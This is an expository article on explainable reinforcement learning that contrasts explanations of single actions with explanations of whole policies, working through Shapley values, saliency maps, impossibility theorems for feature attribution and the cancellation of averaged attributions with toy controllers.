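# Explaining single actions and explaining overall behaviour in learned controllers

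## What it means to explain one action, and what it means to explain a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used this method to produce controllers that play video games, move robots and run fusion experiments. In most recent work the controller is a neural network, and its parameters do not show a reader why it turned left or braked. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain such behaviour. Many of its methods explain one action at a time by identifying the inputs that led to it. The people who build or rely on a controller often want a broader account of how it behaves.

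### A controller with two inputs

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a controller small enough to work through by hand. A vehicle drives towards a destination in a city, and at each junction a road sign shows a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. The second points left and reads 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives.

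The controller's *state* is what it observes at one moment, and the separate items in the state are its *features*. For the vehicle, the features are direction and distance, and the two states are (right, 10) and (left, 2). The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. A *run*, or episode, is one pass through the environment from start to end. It involves two decisions for this vehicle and often thousands for a video game.

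The *visited distribution* is how often each state occurs when the policy is in control. The vehicle makes one decision at each junction, so each of its two states has a share of one half. The state (left, 10) has a share of zero, since the vehicle never meets such a sign. These shares depend on the policy as well as the city, because a vehicle that turned left at the first junction would then meet different signs. A photograph classifier does not influence which photographs it receives. This is one reason why methods built for classifiers need care when applied to controllers.

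### Three ways to attribute one action

An *attribution* gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output of the network. When the features are the pixels of an image, a heatmap of these numbers is a *saliency map*. Gradients, perturbations and Shapley values are *post-hoc* methods, which researchers apply after training without changing the network. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these methods with intrinsic interpretability, where researchers build the model in a readable form from the start, for instance as a small decision tree.

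The gradient is the simplest way to attribute an output to its input features. For an input x and an output f(x), feature i receives ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a braking controller might leave the brake off at gaps above 40 metres and increase the pressure linearly as the gap shrinks from 40 metres to zero, where it reaches full pressure. At a gap of 20 metres, its gradient is −1/40 of full pressure per metre. At 60 metres, the gradient is zero because a metre more or less doesn't change the braking, even though the gap is the controller's only input.

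Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, grant that gradients are quick to compute and exactly defined, but argue that gradient maps of game screens are hard to interpret. The pixel change that moves the output fastest tends to produce an image that no game would show.

Perturbation replaces the tiny change with a visible one. The researcher hides or alters part of the input, runs the network again and measures how far the output moves. Greydanus and colleagues blur the screen of an Atari video game around one pixel (i, j), by mixing the frame I with a blurred copy A of itself:

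I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The sign ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a soft mask, largest at the chosen pixel and fading with distance. They then compare the raw action scores z, which the network turns into action probabilities, with and without the blur:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarging the result gives a saliency map for that frame.

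A researcher who removes part of the screen has to put something in its place, and no replacement is neutral. A grey square removes the ball from a game of Pong but adds edges and a colour that were not there before. Blurring the ball gives the network less certain information about where it is. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods of this kind, including one that covers the screen with many random masks.

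Hiding one feature at a time can also miss the effect of features that carry the same information, as in the road sign example. Suppose the researcher hides the arrow on the first sign and fills it in from what the vehicle normally meets. A distance of 10 miles goes with an arrow to the right, so the vehicle still turns right. If the researcher hides the distance instead, the vehicle still turns right because the arrow is visible. Each feature scores zero, even though the sign as a whole determined the turn.

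The *Shapley value* deals with this by revealing the features one after another, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds when its turn comes. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide credit among the members of a coalition. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(C) be the output when only the features in a subset C are known. Feature i then receives

φᵢ = Σ over all C ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

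The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The second is what i adds at that point.

For the turn at the first junction, the output is the probability of turning right. This is 1 if the arrow, the distance, or both are known. If neither is known, it is the average over the visited distribution. The vehicle turns right at one junction and left at the other, so v(∅) = ½. The two features can be added in two orders, each with weight ½. The arrow adds 1 − ½ = ½ if it comes first and 1 − 1 = 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ¼. The same calculation gives ¼ for the distance. The two values sum to ½, which is the difference between the probability of turning right here and the average probability.

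Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The first is that the contributions add up in the way just described. The second is that a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the third is that two features that always add the same amount get the same number. The fourth is that if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the same weighted sum of its contributions in those two games.

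### Filling in what is unknown

Neither the proof nor the network determines v(C). *ReShap* (2026) notes that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, and that crude masking can create states unlike any from training. The two common ways around this problem can give opposite answers about the same network.

The *conditional* way, used in the sum above, averages the policy's output over the visited states that agree with the known features. The *marginal* way keeps the known features and draws the missing ones from the visited distribution, whether or not they fit the known ones. If the distance is fixed at 10 miles and the arrow is unknown, a researcher using the marginal way runs the network on both (right, 10) and (left, 10), even though the vehicle never meets a (left, 10) sign.

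Suppose the network uses only the arrow. It turns right on one of these signs and left on the other, so the probability given the distance alone falls to ½. The arrow then receives ½ and the distance 0. A second network uses only the distance, turning right at 10 miles and left at 2. It drives the same route as the first on every run, but its marginal attributions are reversed, with 0 for the arrow and ½ for the distance. The conditional method gives ¼ and ¼ for both networks because it uses only states in which they agree.

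Defenders of the marginal method value its guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They argue that a neural network rarely ignores any input completely, so the guarantee matters little, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. Both positions seem reasonable, but for different purposes. Someone who wants to know what the network computes, including how it responds to impossible signs, needs the marginal figures. The conditional figures better show which information is enough to predict the action on the roads the vehicle actually drives.

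Either way, the computation grows quickly, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Beechey and colleagues estimate that exact computation is feasible up to about the size of a small Minesweeper board, with 16 features and some 175,000 states. Larger problems need approximations. According to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the existing ones were mainly for single predictions, which don't depend on one another as a controller's successive decisions do.

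### The same turn, different numbers

An attribution therefore depends on both the policy and the state. The two networks with identical routes show that it depends on the policy. It also changes with the state: at the second junction, each feature contributes −¼ to turning right, because the sign there makes a right turn less likely than average.

The *baseline*, the reference input or distribution against which the researcher measures the contribution, matters just as much. If the same vehicle drives in a city where nine out of ten of its decisions fall at junctions of the first kind, it turns right 90% of the time on average. The sign then has only the remaining 0.1 to account for, and each feature receives 0.05 instead of 0.25. These values differ only because the vehicle encounters a different mix of junctions, while the network, the sign and the turn stay the same.

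Then there is the output. Beechey and colleagues separate the action itself from the reward that the vehicle goes on to collect, and both of these from an estimate of that reward. They give the vehicle −1 for every turn and +10 for arriving, and a wrong turn at the second junction ends the run. With the conditional method, direction and distance receive equal numbers in every case:

| Output to explain | Each feature at (right, 10) | Each feature at (left, 2) |
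|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Reward that the vehicle goes on to collect | 0 | +2.5 |
| Estimate of that reward | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, a left turn leads to the goal by a route of the same length, so the sign decides the turn but doesn't change the reward. It lowers the estimate of total reward, because a vehicle at that sign can expect 8, while the average over both junctions is 8.5. The sign therefore helped, did nothing or hurt, depending on whether the researcher chose to explain the turn, the reward or the estimate.

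*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a less artificial example from chess. Stockfish, a chess program, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it from the board greatly changes the estimated values of both the position and the bishop move. Earlier methods that score a piece by either of these changes therefore mark White's queen as important.

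Puri and colleagues instead compare the bishop move with the alternatives. They convert the value estimates of all legal moves into shares that sum to 1, and measure Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share when a piece is removed. Removing the queen hurts all moves about equally, so Δp stays small. They also compute a number K, which is 1 when the shares of the other moves keep their proportions and falls towards 0 as those proportions shift. The final score is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is high only when both K and Δp are high. This corrects the map as an explanation of why the move was chosen, although the queen was the right piece to highlight for explaining how good White's position is.

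The same distinction appears in work on Atari games, where many networks output both a policy and an estimate of future reward. Greydanus and colleagues draw a separate saliency map for each output and find that the salient regions generally differ a lot. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applies their blur to a different kind of network and reports a policy map centred on the path the player is about to take and a value map that extends to possible paths further ahead.

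### Local and global explanation

All of the numbers so far are *local explanations*, meaning that each concerns one decision in one state. A *global explanation* is meant to describe the policy over many states. "It brakes when the gap is small" is a global explanation. It covers every state with a small gap, including states nobody has examined, and it implies that the controller would not have braked had the gap been large. "It aims at the tunnel", a common description of programs that play the brick-breaking game Breakout, goes further because it describes actions over many frames as steps towards a result, a relationship that no single frame contains.

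Even the road-sign vehicle shows how much a global claim adds. "It follows the arrow" and "it turns right at 10 miles and left at 2" both fit every run so far, but they predict different turns at a sign that reads (left, 10), which could well appear once someone changes the destination.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) lists three uses for global explanations: evaluating what an agent (the field's word for the program that acts) can do, choosing between agents, and deciding when to trust a recommendation. It also identifies the number of states as the obstacle. Nobody can read 175,000 attributions for a toy version of Minesweeper, and a car would have even more.

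In the history given by *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), explanations of single actions came before explanations of whole policies. When a trainee operator chose a wrong action, an early system by Elizalde and colleagues (2007) displayed the one variable that an expert had marked as relevant to the decision. For whole policies, Hayes and Shah (2017) later generated summaries of how robot controllers behave, and Amir and Amir (2018) picked out the important states from an agent's runs.

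The terms "local" and "global" were already used in supervised learning, where models are trained on labelled examples and a local explanation concerns the prediction for one data point. Milani and colleagues trace much of the recent interest to the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, which began with supervised learning and later included reinforcement learning. By 2020 the two kinds of explanation were distinct enough for Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) to combine them in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, by laying saliency maps over summaries of an agent's play.

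Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between explaining an action and explaining a policy. For example, a common technique fits a decision tree to imitate a network. Milani and colleagues group such trees with methods that explain single actions, because a reader can follow the branches for any one state. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, groups them with explanations of policies, because the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of each action follows from it. He also puts sequences of actions in a separate category, between the single action and the policy, and finds no agreed taxonomy in the field. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) uses "global" more broadly, to include explanations of the learning scheme and of the agent's model of its task.

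### From attributions to claims about behaviour

Researchers routinely use explanations of single actions to study a policy's overall behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) points out that reinforcement learning researchers often use saliency maps to assess an agent's behaviour over many frames, whereas researchers working on image classifiers use them to see which pixels mattered in one picture.

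In Pong, for example, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three runs, 2,000 frames each, for an agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. In a typical scene, the ball approaches the agent's paddle and the saliency map highlights little except the paddle, hardly even the ball. They infer that the agent carries out a precise series of actions to exploit the fully predictable movements of the ball and opponent, and they take this as evidence that it has overfitted to this opponent. But the videos include no games against other opponents, which would be needed to test whether it has overfitted.

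The inference may be right, but the method blurs only the current frame, and the network also has a memory of the earlier, unblurred frames. A faint ball on the map means that the latest picture of the ball added little to what the network already had. This is equally consistent with an agent that plays out a fixed routine and one that tracks the ball closely from frame to frame.

Beechey and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. In one Minesweeper position, unopened squares that hide mines received negative attributions for expected reward. A natural explanation is that their unopened state makes the agent more likely to open them, which lowers the expected reward. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis and compute separate attributions for the probability of opening each square. These support the explanation, but the original attributions alone did not establish it.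 The researchers also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning behind a choice.

If the gap received the largest attribution in one state where the car braked, someone may infer that the braking controller brakes when the gap is small. They may draw the same conclusion if the gap received the largest attributions across ten thousand states from hundreds of runs. The larger collection guards against relying on one unusual state, but the researcher must still decide which states to collect and how to combine attributions that can change sign from one junction to the next. A feature can also score high in every state while pushing the brake in the opposite direction from the one the claim assumes.

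## What proofs say about inferring behaviour from one attribution

People tend to read a positive attribution as a prediction that raising the feature a little would make the action more likely, and a zero as a prediction that changing the feature would not affect the action. Both predictions concern states near the one being explained, so they already go a small step beyond explaining an action towards explaining a policy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a large family of methods, a reader who relies on the attribution to make either prediction does no better than guessing in the worst case.

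### Grading the reader's verdict

Bilodeau and colleagues set up the problem as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour within a distance δ on either side of a state x. For example, one hypothesis might be that the model's output rises with the feature throughout this neighbourhood, and the other that it falls. Someone who sees the attributions at x, but not the model, has to choose between the two. They can use any decision rule, including one that chooses at random.

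Doctors grade a diagnostic test by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Here models take the place of patients, and the grade depends on the worst model in the class, where a doctor would use an average:

sensitivity = the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the reader answers "rising"

specificity = the lowest probability, over all falling models, that the reader answers "falling"

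A reader who ignores the attribution and answers "rising" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For such a reader the two always sum to 1, so a useful explanation ought to push the sum higher. According to the main theorem, no rule for reading the attributions can do this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if its attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of its attributions for each model. Shapley values meet both conditions, so SHAP, the standard software for computing Shapley values of a model's output, does too. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to x, also meets both.

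The proof also needs two assumptions. The class of models must include piecewise linear functions that bend in different places, a condition neural networks easily meet. The baseline must give some weight to inputs outside the neighbourhood, because the proof works by changing the model there.

### Two controllers with the same attribution

Suppose a controller brakes with a probability that depends only on the car's position x across its lane, where x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The car spends equal time at every position, and this distribution is the baseline. A researcher explains the output at x = 0.1 and wants to know how the controller behaves between −0.1 and 0.3. Because position is the only feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the braking probability at 0.1 minus the average braking probability.

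Controller A's braking probability is 0 up to x = −0.1, rises linearly to 1 at 0.3, falls linearly to 0 at 0.5 and stays there. Controller B is the mirror image of A around 0.1, so its probability rises from 0 at −0.3 to 1 at −0.1 and then falls to 0 at 0.3. Each graph is a triangle with base 0.6 and height 1. Its area of 0.3, divided by the lane width of 2, gives an average braking probability of 0.15. At x = 0.1, both controllers brake with probability 0.5, so both attributions are 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. But if the car drifts 0.2 to the right, the braking probability becomes 1 under A and 0 under B.

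Two more controllers show how changing only distant behaviour affects the attribution. Controller C copies A but also brakes near the left edge. Its probability of braking there is 1 from −1 to −0.4, then falls to 0 at −0.2. Controller D copies C, except that it keeps braking with probability 1 from 0.3 to the right edge.

| Controller | Braking at −0.1 | Braking at 0.1 | Braking at 0.3 | Average over the lane | Attribution at 0.1 |
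|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | +0.35 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | +0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

Controller B shows that a positive attribution does not imply a rising output. A zero attribution does not imply insensitivity either, since controller C receives a zero although its braking probability goes from 0 to 1 within the neighbourhood. Controllers A, C and D behave identically there, yet their attributions are positive, zero and negative respectively.

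For a single feature, A and B provide nearly the whole proof. Suppose a reader who sees an attribution of 0.35 answers "rising" with probability q. A is a rising model with this attribution, so the sensitivity is at most q. B is a falling model with the same attribution, so the specificity is at most 1 − q, and the two sum to at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the attributions of a sum of single-feature functions add up in the same way.

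### How much the theorem covers

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class. Nobody trained controllers A to D, and the theorem does not estimate how often training produces networks like them. A reader could be right about most real networks and still have a sensitivity of zero by this definition.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with trained neural networks on eight datasets, including tests of whether attributions could identify which feature to change to get a different output and whether a network relies on a feature it should ignore. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed about as well as guessing, which suggests that the failure described by the theorem is not limited to contrived functions. The experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, so they do not show how often the failure occurs in trained controllers.

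Linear models are an exception. If the output is a + wx and the average of x over the baseline is m, the attribution is w(x − m). Its sign alone doesn't show whether increasing x raises the output, because a positive w gives a negative attribution whenever x is below m. But a reader who knows that the model is linear can divide the attribution by x − m to recover w, which is the model's slope everywhere. This works unless x = m, where the attribution is zero for any w.

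The theorem also doesn't apply to infinitesimal changes, for which the gradient gives the right answer. At x = 0.1 the gradient is +2.5 for A and −2.5 for B, so it distinguishes two controllers that no complete method can. But it doesn't show how far the slope continues, so a reader couldn't tell from A's gradient that braking becomes less likely again above x = 0.3.

Several of the methods used on controllers fall outside the theorem. The blur scores of Greydanus and colleagues are squared distances, which are neither complete nor linear, and the chess scores of Puri and colleagues aren't linear either. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make these methods better guides to nearby behaviour. For SHAP, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* covers the marginal way of filling in unknown features and leaves the conditional way to future work. The lane example applies to both, because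 the two ways coincide when there is only one feature and no others to fill in.

Some researchers respond by dropping one of the theorem's conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness as too restrictive and keeps linearity. It first chooses attributions for the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds these up to explain more complicated models. The proof may not apply to such a method, but its users would still have to show that its attributions predict what the model does nearby. Correlated features are a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues, with a proof, that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

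Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide what one wants to know about the model and then run it repeatedly to find out. Two runs, at 0.1 and 0.3, are enough to tell A from B. To check a claim about a whole neighbourhood, a researcher can sample states from it at random. If the claim fails in 5% of the neighbourhood, the chance that 100 independent samples all miss the failures is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. These tests are easy to run on a controller with a few named features, but harder when the input is a game screen, because the researcher must first construct altered states that make sense.

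### What one explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly what an explanation at one point tells anyone about a model. Before the explanation, the reader knows the model's output at that point and a class the model belongs to. The explanation rules out every model in the class that would have produced a different explanation there. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models have lower Rademacher complexity, meaning that even the best of them can't fit randomly assigned labels as closely as the best model could before.

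By this standard, the gradient at a point is uninformative about differentiable functions in general. It rules out every function with a different slope there, but the remaining functions can change slope right next to the point and match almost any values elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP on decision trees and for counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have led to a different output.

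Proofs also show that an attribution can support inferences about behaviour if the reader knows more about the model. SHAP is informative for shallow trees, and gradients are informative for functions with small slope and curvature. For example, if the slope at x is 2.5 and the reader knows it never changes by more than 5 per unit of x, the output must keep rising for at least another half unit. The gradient alone would not support this conclusion. Certifying that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood also makes it informative.

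Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions point by point is "doomed to fail for fundamental mathematical reasons". This seems too strong for some uses. The slope at one point is a fact about the network even if it doesn't determine the rest of the function, and an engineer studying that one decision may want exactly this fact. The conclusion is much more convincing for someone trying to learn how a controller behaves in general. Their analysis concerns tables of named features, so it should also apply to an action probability computed from such features.

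### Explaining the wrong quantity

All of this assumes that the reader knows which output the attributions describe. With controllers, readers often don't, because a saliency map for the action looks much like one for the expected reward. Beechey and colleagues call the three things people may want to explain *behaviour*, *outcomes* and *predictions*. In the road-sign example, these are the turn, the reward the vehicle later collects, and the estimate of that reward.

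Explanations of behaviour, predictions and outcomes differ in what the researcher recomputes when a feature is hidden. For behaviour, the researcher recomputes the probability of the action, and for predictions, the existing estimate of the expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. Both use the conditional average from the road-sign example. For outcomes, the researcher makes the agent act on the averaged probabilities whenever it is in the state being explained, leaves its policy unchanged everywhere else, and calculates the new expected return.

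Tic-Tac-Toe shows how much the answers can differ. Beechey and colleagues consider an agent that plays X perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the expected return is zero from every state the agent meets. In the position they analyse, the opponent moved first and now threatens to complete a line, so the agent must mark the bottom-centre square to avoid losing.

For the prediction, the average estimate over the matching states is zero no matter which squares are known. Revealing another square therefore doesn't change the average, so all nine squares receive an attribution of zero.

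The outcome calculation gives a different result. Suppose, for illustration, that a loss counts as −1 and that an agent with the whole board hidden would choose the bottom-centre square 40% of the time. It would lose 60% of games, for an expected return of −0.6. With the whole board visible, it always blocks and the return is 0. The calculation divides this difference of 0.6 among the squares, giving credit to those that help the agent find the block. In the attributions that Beechey and colleagues compute, the opponent's two marks score highest.

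Someone who mistook the prediction map for an explanation of the move would conclude that the agent ignores the board, even though the opponent's marks determine its next move in this position. These zeros have a different cause from controller C's zero. Controller C's output was changing steeply, but its distant behaviour happened to cancel the attribution. Here the zeros correctly describe an estimate that never changes, but they don't describe the move.

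The same piece of information can even receive attributions of opposite sign, depending on what is being explained. In a small version of Mastermind, Beechey and colleagues hide a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and the agent has three guesses. When the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA, it gets the clue that one letter is in the right position. This leaves two candidates, AB and BA, and the agent tries BA. The clue receives a large positive attribution for the choice of BA and for the return, since it narrows down the codes. It receives a large negative attribution for the estimate of the return, because a clue of zero would have left only one candidate and the agent would have been better off.

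Researchers have mixed up these quantities. Beechey and colleagues list several earlier studies that applied SHAP to the network's estimate of future reward, which explains its predictions but not its choice of action. Choosing the right output avoids this error, but the one that Bilodeau and colleagues identified remains. In the lane example, the attributions were for the braking probability itself, and they still did not distinguish A from B.

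### Explanations that state where they hold

A local explanation can avoid the false inferences if it specifies the states for which it is true. For controller A, the explanation could be that braking becomes more likely as the car moves right from −0.1 to 0.3. This is true of A and false of B, and it does not cover positions further right, where A's behaviour reverses.

In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) compute explanations of this form for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Their method needs states made up of discrete factors, such as a row, a column and a destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical factors, plus 1 for each non-numerical factor that differs. Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1.

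The explanation of an action has two parts. The *robustness region* contains every state that can be reached from the original by moving between neighbouring states in which the policy takes the same action. The *minimal counterfactuals* are the closest states in which the policy does something else. To find both, the program starts at the original state and runs the policy on each of its neighbours. If the action is the same, the program adds that neighbour to the region and goes on to check its neighbours. Otherwise, it records the state as a counterfactual and does not continue the search from there.

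Elashkin and Grumberg prove that every state the search puts in the region belongs there, and that a shortened version of the search finds exactly the minimal counterfactuals. The proofs are short because the search visits states in order of distance and queries the policy itself for each action, rather than an approximation that could disagree with the network. In effect, the search applies the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend to every state in the region, and it provides the kind of neighbourhood guarantee that Günther and colleagues require.

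The main example is Taxi, a standard toy problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and the trained policy picks the passenger up. The region has 3 states, which differ only in the destination, so the policy makes the pickup wherever the passenger wants to go. Moving the taxi or the passenger changes the action. In another state, the taxi has to drive to the passenger, and the trained policy goes south. This region contains 125 of the 500 possible states. A half-trained policy wrongly goes north from the same place, and its region contains only that state.

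The size of a region is hard to interpret without knowing the task. In Taxi, the region for a correct pickup has 3 states, which is what one would hope for because a pickup is only correct in one place. In MiniGrid, a simple grid-world, Elashkin and Grumberg find a region of 2 states for a decision to move forward and call the policy brittle there. They may be right, but a region that small could also mean the decision is precise. An untrained Taxi policy that drives into a wall has a region of 9 states, three times as large as the region for the correct pickup.

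The guarantees also depend on how the user divides the state into factors, because a different division changes which states count as neighbours. If the factors are raw pixels, the nearest counterfactual may mean nothing to a person. The exact search takes longer as the region grows, and the shortened version does not map the whole region.

The region also doesn't show how often the policy visits each state. Only 404 of the 500 combinations in Taxi can occur in the game, but the search passes through the other 96 just as readily. A researcher who cares about what the controller usually does could instead collect attributions along its runs, so that common states count for more. But a plain average of these attributions would be zero for all four braking controllers. Beechey and colleagues prove that this cancellation occurs for any policy when the baseline is the distribution of states the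 policy visits.

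## What averaging attributions preserves and what it cancels

A researcher with attributions from thousands of states has to reduce them to something a person can read. A plain average over the visited states doesn't help, because the attributions cancel. Beechey and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values cancel in this way for each feature and each action separately (Proposition 45).

### Why the plain average is zero

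Let π(s) be the probability that the controller takes a particular action, such as turning right, in state s. Let vₛ(C) be the conditional average of π when only the features in C are known in state s. The Shapley formula defines feature i's attribution φᵢ as a weighted sum of the differences vₛ(C ∪ {i}) − vₛ(C). The weights are the same in every state, so the average of φᵢ across states depends only on the averages of vₛ(C ∪ {i}) and vₛ(C).

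The law of total expectation gives both. If a teacher averages the marks within each class and then averages the class results, weighted by class size, the answer is the average mark of the whole school. Here a "class" is a group of states that agree on the features in C, and vₛ(C) is the average for the group that contains s. With E for the average over the visited distribution,

E[ vₛ(C) ] = E[ E[ π(S) | features in C ] ] = E[ π(S) ]

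The right-hand side doesn't depend on C. Every difference in the formula therefore averages to zero, and so does φᵢ. On the road-sign route, each feature contributes +0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

Beechey and colleagues explain the result by the efficiency condition, which requires the attributions in a state to add up to the difference from the baseline. But efficiency alone guarantees just that the features' averages sum to zero, so one feature could still average +0.1 and another −0.1. Their full proof rules this out using the law of total expectation.

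The same cancellation applies to attributions for the controller's estimate of future reward, but not to attributions for the reward it goes on to collect. For these outcome attributions, the starting point vₛ(∅) is the return from state s if the agent ignored every feature there and acted normally elsewhere. This return differs between states and need not average to the normal return. The road-sign vehicle collects 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second when it reads the sign there, but would collect 8 and 4 without reading it. The average gain is 2.5, or 1.25 per feature.

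Beechey and colleagues leave open whether such averages are useful. In this example the figure has a clear meaning, which is the average value of reading one sign. It doesn't measure how much worse the vehicle would do if every sign on the route were hidden, because each calculation changes the vehicle's behaviour in only one state.

The proof fails for marginal Shapley values because vₛ(C) then includes combinations of features that the controller may never encounter. The plain average is still zero if the explained states and the replacement values come from the same distribution. The calculation starts from a replacement state r, swaps in the features of s one by one, and credits feature i with the change that occurs when it is swapped in. Starting from s and swapping in the features of r in the reverse order produces the same mixtures backwards, so feature i receives the same credit with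 the opposite sign. Each pair of states is equally likely in either direction, so the two contributions cancel in the average.

Researchers often take the replacement values from a separate background sample. If that sample comes from random play and the explained states come from the trained controller, the average attributions need not be zero. Their sum over all features is the difference between the two sets of states in how often the controller would take the action.

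### A rule that needs two features

Dropping the signs before averaging keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling. *ReShap* follows this common practice for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, computing attributions for states from 1,000 episodes and charting each feature's mean absolute attribution. This measures how strongly a feature tends to move the output, but not in which direction or in what circumstances.

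Suppose a controller observes two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. It steers right if they have the same sign and left otherwise. Knowing one feature leaves the probability of steering right at ½, so the first feature added contributes nothing. The second contributes ½ when the signs match and −½ when they differ. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a Shapley value of +0.25 when the controller steers right and −0.25 when it steers left. The conditional and marginal methods agree here because the features are independent.

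The signed mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 0.25. The signed mean is still 0 among states with x₁ = +1, because x₂ is +1 in half of them and −1 in the other half. The researcher can see the rule only by grouping the states by both features.

Two other controllers show how much the summaries miss. One steers right only if the two features' signs differ. The other follows an additive rule and steers right with probability 1 if both features are +1, ½ if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

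| Summary of x₁'s attributions | Right if signs match | Right if signs differ | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean when x₁ = +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Mean when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = +1 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Mean when x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

A chart of mean absolute values would be identical for all three, although two of them take opposite actions in every state. Grouping by pairs of features separates them, but the 16 features in *ReShap*'s chart form 120 pairs and 560 triples, and the chart doesn't show which to try.

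One of the three Ms. Pac-Man policies in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its recorded play, and all of its attributions were negligible. Those values are correct, since an output that never departs from its average leaves no difference to attribute. But if a researcher rescaled the bars to fill the chart, numerical noise would look like a ranking of features. The tiny values also don't show how the network would respond to screens outside those runs.

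Averages can also mislead when a policy outputs a single action rather than a probability for each one, because *ReShap*'s formula then averages the action numbers. The average of actions 2 and 8 is 5, which may be an unrelated movement, and renumbering the actions would change every attribution. Beechey and colleagues avoid this by attributing the probability of each action separately.

### Two features that move together

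Suppose a controller in a game like Pong moves in the same direction as the opponent's paddle, a habit researchers have found in real Pong agents. The ball also always moves in that direction, and up and down are equally common. When the controller moves up, the conditional method splits the credit as it did with the road signs, giving 0.25 each to the paddle and the ball. The marginal method gives 0.5 to the paddle and 0 to the ball, by running the network on states where the two move in opposite directions, which never occur in the game.

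Collecting more states would not remove this ambiguity, because the figures above already use the exact visited distribution. More runs would only bring an estimate closer to 0.25 and 0.25, or to 0.5 and 0. A controller that followed the ball would produce the same recordings and the same conditional values.

Attributions can better distinguish the paddle from the ball if the two sometimes move in opposite directions. Suppose they do so in 1% of states. In the other 99%, the conditional values for the controller's move are still almost equal, at 0.255 for the paddle and 0.245 for the ball. In the 1%, they are 0.745 for the paddle and −0.245 for the ball, which clearly shows that the controller follows the paddle. The mean absolute values over all states are 0.26 and 0.245, so averaging hides most of this evidence. A researcher would learn more by searching the recordings for states where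 the two features disagree and examining only those.

### A mean of zero for a feature that matters

Marginal values can fail even to show which features a network uses, although the paddle example might suggest otherwise. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function on a ring-shaped set of inputs. The function clearly varies with one feature, yet that feature's marginal Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring.

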